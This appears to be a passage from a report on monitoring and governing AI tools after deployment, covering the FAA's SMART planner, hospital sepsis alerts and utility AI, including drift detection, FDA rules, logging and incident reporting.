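Three days after SMART went nationwide, the FAA stopped flights across the United States for at least four hours. According to AVweb, the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

Later accounts support this. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that Bedford traced the failure to a technician from the contractor L3Harris, who was installing a communications router in Arkansas. A first attempt had failed on 21 October. On 13 November the technician forced the change through, and a flood of signals on a backup copper line brought down the network. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and Duffy blames the contractor's configuration, but both place the cause in the telecommunications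 network.

The failure is still a useful example of a staged introduction that went wrong. Senator Maria Cantwell pointed out that 68 earlier installations had caused no incident, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. But 68 independent successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%, and one failure was enough to halt the country's flights. The first attempt in Arkansas was also a clear warning. A rule against retrying a failed installation before finding the cause might have prevented the ground stop.

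### What would have stopped the expansion

At the December hearing, Rep. Hank Johnson asked Bedford which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford named no specific benchmarks, but replied that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project and kept the tool separate from controllers' systems. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reports that Johnson worried that "we are beginning to confuse speed with progress".

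An embedded safety officer could be an effective safeguard if that person can halt the rollout, rather than only advise, and does not answer to the managers responsible for its schedule. Phased testing would likewise support the FAA's case far better if the agency published what it measured in each phase and which results would have stopped SMART from expanding beyond the Washington area.

Bedford explained the expansion by saying that others in aviation wanted to test SMART on routes outside the capital region. This has some merit, because a flight from Miami to Boston crosses the airspace of several centres and a trial around Washington covers only part of the route. If the tool works, every week without it also means longer flights and wasted fuel. But demand from users shows only that they expect SMART to be useful, and is no evidence that anyone has checked what happens when it is wrong.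 The savings so far were also small, at 30 hours of flying in 50 days, so little would have been lost by testing for another 40 days.

With SMART in all 22 centres, the FAA no longer has a region without it to use as a comparison. The FAA could instead run SMART in shadow mode on randomly chosen days, recording its recommendations without showing them to anyone. Doing this in all centres for whole days would work better than choosing individual centres, because a reroute in one centre changes the traffic in the next. The FAA could then compare delays and sector overloads on days with and without the advice. Some flights would miss a saving of about 10 minutes, but the FAA would have a much better idea of whether SMART caused the reported savings and whether achieving them increased controllers' workload.

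## Detecting decline after deployment

A tool that did well in a staged launch can get worse later, even if nobody changes its software, because its model learned patterns from past data and the hospital or power grid around it keeps changing.

### How a good model gets worse

The patients a model monitors may change. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert on an average day. Three weeks after, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average. But the missing patients explain only part of the rise, because even if none of them would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only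 to 14%.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so the alerts may have reflected a real rise in the number of seriously ill patients. They add that even accurate alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

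The same pandemic upset forecasts of electricity demand. These forecasts rely on the calendar, the weather and past consumption, none of which could be used to predict the closure of offices and schools. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, report that existing models performed poorly from the start of the pandemic, which made scheduling power stations harder and more expensive. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found that adding data on people's movements cut the error of day-ahead forecasts by 2 to 4 percentage points, or roughly 25 to 40%. That implies an error of around 8 to 10% without the extra data.

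A change in medical practice can have a similar effect. Epic's first model relied heavily on clinicians' orders. If a hospital began ordering a lactate test for every emergency patient, the order would no longer be a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. A model can also make errors if a hospital installs new equipment or adopts new diagnosis codes, or if a laboratory starts reporting a result in different units.

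Software updates can remove something that worked, like the protective test missing from the 2021 rewrite of NATS's flight planning software.

### What to record and check

For a sepsis alert, monitoring could work like this:

1. Record every score, including those too low to trigger an alert, with the inputs, the time and the model version. Record also whether staff saw an alert and how they responded.
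2. Check the inputs every day. A sudden rise in missing laboratory values, or an average that doubles overnight, usually means a data fault.
3. Count the alerts every week, as a number and as a share of patients.
4. Once outcomes are known, calculate the sensitivity, the positive predictive value and the calibration.
5. Compare each figure with limits set in advance, and notify someone who has the authority to switch the alert off.

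A control chart is a simple way to set limits for the weekly counts. The hospital calculates an average from a stable period and investigates any week whose count is more than three standard deviations from it. The figures from the 24 hospitals show how this would have worked in 2020, with the eight weeks before the first case as the stable period.

| Week | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
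|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight earlier weeks | 921 | 9.0% |
| Upper limit | 1,047 | 10.3% |
| First COVID-19 case | 921 | 9.4% |
| One week later | 911 | 10.6% |
| Two weeks later | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Three weeks later | 1,363 | 20.5% |

The share of patients with alerts passes its limit after one week, and the number of alerts passes its limit after three. The earlier alarm would have come before the number of alerts had risen at all, because hospitals were emptying. A control chart can therefore show that something has changed, but someone still has to find the cause, which is obvious in a pandemic but much less so when a laboratory has changed its units. A single hospital would need wider limits than these because its weekly figures vary more.

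Checks on inputs and alert counts are quick, but they cannot show whether the predictions are still right. That requires outcomes.

### Why detection takes so long

Suppose an alert used to catch 80% of sepsis cases and now catches 70%. The number of confirmed cases that a hospital needs to detect the fall is approximately:

n = [(1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ is the new one. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in sensitivity.

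| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Confirmed cases needed | Time at two cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 528 | 5 years |
| 70% | 137 | 16 months |
| 50% | 17 | 2 months |

In the Tufts data used in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis. At that rate, a hospital would see 137 cases in about 4,200 stays. By the time it had enough evidence of the decline, the alert would have missed about 14 more patients than at its old sensitivity.

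A hospital can shorten the wait by updating its evidence after every case, for example with a cumulative sum (CUSUM). In a simple version, the hospital adds three points when the alert misses a case, subtracts one when it catches a case, and never lets the total go below zero. At a sensitivity of 80%, the total tends to fall by 0.2 points per case, so it stays near zero. At 70%, it tends to rise by the same amount. The hospital investigates when the total reaches a set limit.

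| Limit | Average time to detect a fall to 70% | Average time between false alarms at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 47 cases (5 to 6 months) | 228 cases (about 2 years) |
| 21 points | 74 cases (8 to 9 months) | 655 cases (about 6 years) |

The right limit depends on what happens after an alarm. If someone only has to read 20 patient records, a false alarm every two years is worth accepting to find a fault three months sooner. If the hospital would switch the alert off, it may prefer the higher limit. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) distinguishes monitoring to estimate how performance has changed from monitoring to minimise people's exposure to a faulty model. A hospital with the second aim should be willing to act on weaker evidence, provided that its earlier procedures still work without the alert.

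Demand forecasters have a much easier task because they can compare 24 hourly forecasts with actual demand every day, so a large error shows up almost immediately. They can also correct the model as they go. Obst and colleagues substantially reduced forecast errors by using a Kalman filter, which adjusts the model after each new observation, and by drawing on data from Italy's lockdown to anticipate how French demand would change. The forecasting system in *DA-LSTM* (2023) compares each change in the data with the usual range of such changes to determine when to adapt, so it needs no fixed limit.

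Hospitals could detect a decline sooner by pooling their results. If 100 hospitals each see two cases a week, they accumulate 137 cases in about five days. The maker of the alert is best placed to pool the results. However, a pooled figure could hide a fault at a single hospital.

Someone also has to act on the alarm. In a 2024 survey reported by ONC, the US government's health technology office, 74% of hospitals that used predictive AI said several groups were accountable for evaluating it. The most common were a dedicated committee (66%) and department heads (60%). A committee can decide whether to keep a tool but may not meet for weeks, so a hospital also needs a person on duty who can pause an alert immediately, as Michigan did.

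### When success looks like failure

These calculations assume that the hospital can tell whether each alert was right. A good alert makes this difficult, because doctors may prevent the event it predicted.

Suppose 50 patients would develop organ failure without early treatment. An alert flags 40 of them, along with 60 other patients, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 40%. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent organ failure in 20 of the 40. The records then show only 30 cases, of which the alert flagged 20. The alert's measured sensitivity has fallen to 67% and its positive predictive value to 20%, even though its predictions were the same. A CUSUM chart would soon trigger an investigation of an alert that was working well.

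The error can also go the other way when an alert prompts treatment that counts towards the diagnosis, as in San Diego.

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, measured the size of this problem in a simulation using Stanford patient records. Their models predicted the results of three common laboratory tests, so that software could advise doctors to skip a test when its result was almost certain. If doctors follow that advice, the hospital never learns the results that were easiest to predict. The models can then be scored only on the hard cases, and their measured AUROC was up to 20% below the true figure. The researchers warn that a hospital could scrap a useful tool because of such a low estimate.

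Traffic planners have the same difficulty. If SMART predicts that a sector will be overloaded and planners reroute flights, the overload never happens. Grid operators can largely avoid the problem by calculating what the line loads would have been without their intervention. The problem barely affects demand forecasts, since households do not usually change their consumption in response to them.

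### Withholding some alerts at random

Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a small share of alerts at random. Patients whose alerts are withheld receive ordinary care, so the hospital can see what happens without the advice. If the software withholds 5% of alerts, each of these patients counts 20 times in the calculation, to represent the other 95% as well. In the simulation, this method recovered the true AUROC, but the estimates became less precise as the share of withheld alerts shrank.

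The small number of cases is a serious obstacle for sepsis. If a hospital has two cases a week and its system detects 80% of them, it gets about 83 correct alerts a year. Withholding 5% of those alerts would give it about four cases a year to learn from, far too few to detect a decline. Only a large group of hospitals could use the method at that rate.

The ethical objection is that the hospital would be withholding a warning that might save a patient's life. In the TREWS study, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed promptly had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower. If the alert caused that whole difference, withholding four correct alerts a year would lead to about one additional death every seven years at a single hospital. Across 100 hospitals, which would supply enough cases to be useful, it would lead to about 14 additional deaths a year.

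Supporters can reply that the benefit of most alerts, including TREWS, is unproven, and that this same uncertainty justifies a randomised trial. They can add that patients would still receive ordinary care, and that an undetected fault could harm more people than withholding alerts would. This reply is convincing for a new alert but weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates. The objection has little force for advice to skip a laboratory test, because withholding that advice only means that the patient has the usual blood test.

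A temporary experiment is easier to defend than permanent withholding. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a randomised test on a limited number of cases that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether predictions are changing outcomes. An organisation could repeat the test from time to time. A hospital might also exempt the patients with the highest scores, but it would then not learn how well the alert works for them.

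Other methods don't require withholding anything. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), which uses TREWS as an example, proposes checking calibration only among patients who received standard care. This works if the recorded data account for the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others. It can fail if doctors treat the patients who look most ill and nobody records how ill they looked. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews several methods of this kind, including one designed to separate drift that a model causes from drift with outside causes.

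A hospital can also repeat the random record reviews from its safety case. These reviews are slow and doctors may disagree, but the results do not depend on whether treatment prevented the final event.

### How many hospitals check their models

According to the University of Minnesota, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy with their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to carry out these evaluations. MedTech Dive reports that 79% of the hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from the company that supplied their record system, and that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them.

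ONC's figures for 2024 are higher. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 71% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% had tested them for bias, up from 44%. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, which uses the same surveys, found that 58.1% monitored or re-evaluated their models after introducing them. Including hospitals that checked only some or a few of their models raises the 2024 figures to 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring.

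These figures probably overstate how well hospitals evaluate and monitor AI. About half of the hospitals responded, usually through a senior technology manager. The survey did not establish how thorough the tests were, so a single check on 50 patients could count as an evaluation. In addition, 15% of respondents did not know the answer for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring.

The newest survey suggests that the task has grown. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share in 2024. Of these, 85% used tools from developers other than their record system's supplier. The study does not report how many hospitals tested these tools locally.

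### Change plans and the FDA's unfinished rules

A maker that improves a regulated medical device may need the FDA to review the new version. Repeated reviews could discourage useful updates to a model that needs retraining every year. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get expected changes approved in advance.

The maker of a sepsis alert might ask for approval of a plan to retrain it each year on new records. The plan would specify the data, the tests and the results that a new version must achieve, such as a sensitivity of at least 80% with no more false alarms than before. If the new version passes, the maker documents the change and releases it. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, changes outside the plan's limits need a new review. Adding clinical notes as an input would probably need one.

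Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress formally authorised them. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that the only final AI guidance the FDA's device centre issued in 2025 was on these plans.

These plans control deliberate changes but do not by themselves reveal that an unchanged model has become worse. An FDA draft from January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, warns that performance may degrade in use and says makers should generally have a plan for monitoring it. The draft is still not final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA aims to finish it during the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

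In 2025 the FDA also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which measures, data and monitoring methods work and when human experts should review the output. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA stated in its *Request For Public Comment* that it was not proposing a policy, and the request has not yet led to guidance of its own.

The FDA published another non-binding document in August 2026, a discussion paper on generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering repeated benchmark tests, clinician reviews of sampled outputs, and checks for drift. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper received more than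 500 comments, with a wide range of advice.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues for this exchange of earlier evidence for monitoring. The company, which helps device makers obtain FDA clearance, points out that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. But monitoring can replace earlier evidence only if it is fast enough. A single hospital could take more than a year to notice a ten-point fall in sensitivity, and many hospitals do not monitor all their models. The exchange would be much safer if makers had to collect results from all their customers and act on them. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

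A Senate discussion draft would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

### When the supplier changes the language model

The maker of a conventional sepsis alert decides when to change its model. A tool built on a language model may instead depend on another company, which can update the model on its own servers. The tool's advice may then change overnight at every hospital that uses it, even though its screens and instructions stay the same.

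Lenz explains that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release. But if the supplier makes the change without telling anyone, the toolmaker may not know there is anything to verify.

Innolitics suggests rerunning a fixed set of test cases every night. The correct answers are already known, so there is no need to wait for outcomes. A set of 137 cases could reveal a fall from 80% to 70% overnight instead of after 16 months. The toolmaker should run each case several times before relying on the results, because a language model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has updated it.

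A fixed test can reveal a change in the model but not in the patients, so the hospital still has to monitor outcomes. If the supplier trains a later model on the test cases, the scores will rise without any improvement in the advice. The toolmaker should therefore keep the cases private and bar the supplier by contract from training on them. Free-text advice also needs someone to judge it. Doctors who rated the same visits in the first Penda study often disagreed, so a small sample of reviews could easily miss a modest decline.

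A toolmaker can avoid unexpected changes to the model by paying for access to a fixed version, with advance notice of any replacement and time to test it. But the supplier may eventually withdraw the old version, and the toolmaker then has to test a new one on the supplier's schedule.

According to Covington, the FDA asks in its discussion paper which contracts and technical controls would help makers detect and respond to supplier updates. The FDA also proposes a voluntary file in which suppliers could give it confidential information about their models. Innolitics reports that the information could include commitments to announce updates. But suppliers have little reason to disclose this information unless their customers insist on it.

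The change controls that American utilities already apply could miss an unannounced update to an AI model. If a grid assistant sends its questions to a model on a supplier's servers, the supplier can change that model without changing any file on the utility's own computers. Aviation may take a stricter approach, because the documented change process that EASA proposes seems to rule out unannounced updates.

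## Logs, incident reports and outside inspection

By the time someone investigates a bad outcome, the supplier may have replaced the model and staff may remember events differently, so the findings depend on what the organisation recorded at the time.

### What an investigator needs

Suppose a patient dies of sepsis six hours after a nurse dismissed an alert. The model may have underestimated the risk because a lactate result was missing. It may have produced a high score later, while the alert was still silenced, so the score never appeared on the screen. The nurse may have had a good reason to doubt the warning, or may have been looking after 12 other patients. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the patient's ordinary medical record may not show which one is right.

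| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| What information did the software have? | Every input and the time it arrived, including missing values |
| Which software was running? | The version of the model, the threshold and other settings and, for a language model, its instructions |
| What did the person see? | The advice as displayed, and any alert that the software held back |
| What did the person do? | Each response, with its time |
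| Why? | A brief reason given at the time, and the workload on that shift |

The log has to keep the inputs the model used when it gave its advice. If a laboratory corrects a result the next day and the database keeps only the new value, rerunning the model may not reproduce the advice that clinicians saw.

The records also need a common clock. The US-Canada task force on the 2003 blackout had trouble putting events in order because many recorders were not synchronised. American reliability standards now require recorders at important substations to keep time to within two milliseconds. These standards cover electrical events such as a breaker opening, but not the advice shown on an operator's screen.

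Logs from a conventional model are cheap to store. A hospital that scores 100 patients every hour produces 2,400 records a day, and at 10 kilobytes each, a year's records take up about 9 gigabytes. It is harder to collect staff's reasons for how they respond to alerts. Busy staff who must comment on every alert will type anything to close the box, but if they are first asked after the patient dies, knowing the outcome will affect their answers. A hospital could ask for a reason only when staff reject a serious warning, and interview them soon after any incident.

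The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and will require the organisations using them to keep those logs for at least six months. People notice a blackout immediately, so the logs will still exist when someone looks into it. But a patient may not learn of a missed cancer for years, and by then the logs may have been deleted.

### Why rerunning the model may not be enough

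If a hospital has kept the inputs, the settings and the right version of a conventional model, an investigator can usually reproduce the model's score. The investigator can then change one input at a time, for example by adding a missing lactate result, to see what caused the error.

Language model outputs are harder to reproduce. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) attributes the difficulty of reproducing AI systems to nondeterministic models and to the data, configurations and policies on which their behaviour depends. If a model gives dangerous advice one time in 20 when it receives a particular set of notes, an investigator who reruns it 20 times still has a 36% chance of seeing no dangerous advice. The organisation has to save the original output because it may never be able to produce it again.

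Asking the model to explain its advice afterwards does not solve this, because the explanation is newly generated text and may not describe what produced the advice.

### What energy utilities can supply

Utilities record a great deal about their grids, but Sean Burri, an engineer at Dominion Energy, writes in Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026) that many keep separate databases for operations, maintenance and customer service. Wilden's expert thinks most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's actions, but this is one person's judgement and therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is.

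An article in Utility Dive discusses AI tools that help utilities comply with CIP-015-1, a standard for monitoring security inside their own networks. A utility without adequate records would have to either tell auditors that it cannot explain the tool's decisions, which the article calls a violation, or reconstruct an explanation afterwards, which may be worse. The article advises utilities to ask suppliers, before signing a contract, how a tool documents each decision in real time.

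New York's regulators have started with a more basic step, finding out what AI the utilities use. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. The first reports were due within 60 days, by about mid-November. The order applies to gas, water and electric utilities, as Walton (2026) notes in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

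Each utility has to list every use of AI in its operations and disclose its policies, procedures and protocols, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. Utility Dive reports that the order defines an AI system as one that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". This includes tools that only advise, whether or not they are safety components. The drawback is that a switching adviser could end up on the same list as dozens of customer service tools. The examples made public so far are mostly customer service or planning tools. Con Edison mentions customer service, inspections and mapping, and National Grid uses software called GridCARE to find spare capacity for large new customers.

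An investigator could learn from an inventory that a tool existed and who was responsible for it, but not what it recommended at 15:46 on a given day. A supplier could also change the model several times between reports. The order may not cover the New York ISO, which dispatches the power plants and runs the most important control room in the state, because the ISO answers mainly to federal regulators.

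Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, have asked the state's utility regulator for a similar review. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that their October petition cites statements by two energy companies, Avangrid and Eversource, about adopting AI. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, the petition seeks details of each system, the level of human oversight, and the outside suppliers involved. The supplier details matter because a utility may not hold the logs of a model that runs on a supplier's computers. The petition does not oblige the utilities to provide anything unless the regulator acts on it.

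Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that, as of August, no state utility commission had specifically addressed operational AI. Only Arizona's had opened a formal examination, with questions about forecasting, procurement and planning.

### Medical device reports and recalls

Healthcare has had compulsory incident reporting for decades, but only for products that count as medical devices. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a device that may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Individual doctors can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

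Incident reporting suits visible device failures, such as a pump that stops or a catheter that breaks. When software gives a wrong risk score, nothing is visibly broken, so staff may not think to report the software.

Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 (25%). Another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. A form with fields for the model version, the output and the user's response would help with many of these.

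Recalls provide firmer evidence of faults. A recall may withdraw a product from use, but for software it often means a correction. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found 182 recalls among 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised. The recalls involved 60 devices, or about 6%. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors, though some recalls may have concerned faults in the equipment around the AI.

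A tool that falls outside device regulation may not appear in either record. Its maker doesn't have to report problems to the FDA, although a hospital can log them in its own incident system or share them with a patient safety organisation. Other hospitals might never hear of them. The weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model became widely known because researchers at Michigan tested it on their own patients and published the results, and few hospitals have the staff to run such a study.

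### Confidential reports and accident investigations

Aviation makes it easier for people to report their own mistakes. In the United States, pilots, controllers, dispatchers and mechanics can write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes names before publishing a report. The FAA will usually not fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation they report within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA runs a similar scheme for railways that choose to take part.

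These reports rely heavily on the reporter's own account, so a controller can describe bad advice from software, but only if they know software was involved. A SMART reroute passes through several reviewers before it reaches the controller, so a controller who receives 12 extra aircraft may report only heavy traffic. The FAA could fix this by numbering each recommendation and attaching the number to the flight's record, so that an analyst could later connect the report to the advice.

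Accident investigators have better evidence and more authority, but they usually become involved only after something serious has happened. The NTSB is independent of the FAA and can examine any factor it considers relevant, so it can investigate the role of AI even if reporting forms have no field for it. US law also keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages, which helps separate finding the cause from assigning blame. After the 2025 collision near Washington, the NTSB could determine to the second when the tower's conflict alert activated. To trace events involving SMART as precisely, it would need the original forecast, the recommendation and each reviewer's decision. The audit that House Democrats have requested from the GAO could check, before an accident happens, whether the FAA keeps these records.

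Complete logs can also show that a tool did not contribute to an incident. They would let an outsider confirm, without relying on the FAA's word, that SMART played no part in the ground stop of 13 November.

Road crashes are harder to trace because police reports typically record what kind of traffic signal was present, but not what set its timing. Many modern signal controllers log every change to a tenth of a second. The log would show what set the timing if the city kept it and someone requested it.

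### When the records are wrong

An organisation can have all the required documents and still be less safe than those documents indicate. In April 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit of 45 FAA computer systems whose failure could severely disrupt air traffic. MeriTalk reports that the FAA had not fully implemented 1,836 of 16,245 required security controls, or 11.3%. Documentation of the controls was out of date for 38 of the systems. The auditors also found that some controls marked as implemented did not meet the requirements, so officials lacked reliable information about how the safeguards were working.

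The figure of 1,836 came from the FAA's own documentation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General finds weaknesses with FAA’s security controls for high-impact systems*. That documentation was unreliable, so the true number could well be higher. It could also be lower if staff had installed some protections without updating the files.

The FAA blamed limited funding, technical constraints and operational complexity. According to FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds*, the FAA accepted all four recommendations and planned to carry them out by 31 December 2026. Its explanation is believable, because some older systems would need major modification or replacement. But it does not explain why anyone marked a control as implemented when it was not, since recording a gap needs no new equipment. A 2021 review had already found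 that the FAA classed these systems as high-impact without fully adding the protections that the class requires, according to AVweb's *FAA Audit*.

The audit is a reason to distrust a safety case that supports "staff review every alert" with only a ticked box. It dealt with cybersecurity, so it provides no evidence about the accuracy of AI advice. The FAA tracks these security weaknesses in a tool called SMART, which is unrelated to the traffic planner of the same name.

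Inspectors can test such claims without checking every control. If 2% of the other 14,409 controls did not work as recorded, nearly 290 protections would be faulty or missing. An inspector who tested 149 of those controls at random would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one that failed.

Logs also need protection from people whose mistakes they might reveal. A separate GAO audit found that the FAA had fully implemented only three of seven objectives for defending its networks, according to Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight*. Control over privileged users was among the unfinished work. Such users may be able to change or delete logs, so an organisation should keep a second copy that the team running the system cannot alter.

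### Harm, missing evidence and suspicion

A recall over wrong measurements documents a fault, but establishing harm requires tracing an injury or an outage to that fault. The 108 device reports in which AI might have contributed do not establish such a link, so they are only leads for an investigator.

New York's regulators list hallucinations, bias and "functional brittleness" as potential risks of AI, and say it is still unclear how much the state's utilities use it. That justifies asking questions, but it does not show that AI has made the grid less reliable.

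RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that an AI might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if doing so improved the grid's performance. A badly chosen objective could have that effect, but RAND presents the diversion only as a possibility.

An absence of reports is weak reassurance when most incidents go unreported. If no reports arrive in a year, the expected number of reports could still be as high as three, at 95% confidence. If only one incident in 20 leads to a report, up to 60 incidents may have occurred. Changes in the count are just as ambiguous. US aviation organisations reported 562 cybersecurity incidents in 2022, 151 in 2024 and 352 in 2025. Without knowing how willing they were to report, nobody can tell how much of the variation reflects a change in the number of attacks.

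### Who should see the records

Disclosure mainly helps others avoid the same failure. A fault that occurs once in ten years at one utility would occur about ten times a year across 100 similar utilities, but they would notice the pattern only if they shared their reports. Disclosure also lets regulators and researchers check suppliers' claims instead of taking them on trust.

Publishing everything would be a mistake, however, because a public list of the software in every control room would help an attacker choose a target. Detailed logs also contain patients' notes and grid measurements, and many organisations already struggle to protect such data. Utility Dive reports that in a survey of 1,889 organisations by the security company Netwrix, 71% could not quickly determine which accounts had access to which data. Netwrix has an interest in finding this problem, but even half that figure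 would be worrying.

If a hospital uses its logs to discipline nurses whenever a dismissed alert turns out to be right, nurses will learn to accept every alert, and human review will get worse. Companies also have to weigh the risk of punishment when deciding whether to report themselves. According to Mondaq, NERC considers self-reporting and cooperation when it sets penalties. This gives companies some encouragement to report, but much less than aviation's confidential scheme gives individuals.

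Most of these objections concern who reads the records and give little reason not to keep them. A hospital or utility could hold complete logs itself, release them in confidence to investigators after a serious incident, and publish only counts and general lessons. Suppliers could protect their trade secrets in the same way. The larger problem is the time it takes to read the logs, which would be a burden for a small rural hospital. It therefore makes sense to review only serious incidents and a small random sample of the rest.

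A random sample would also be an easy way to find out whether the expert in Wilden's article is right. New York's commission could pick ten recommendations from the past six months at each utility and give the utility a week to provide the inputs, the model version, the advice and the operator's response for each.
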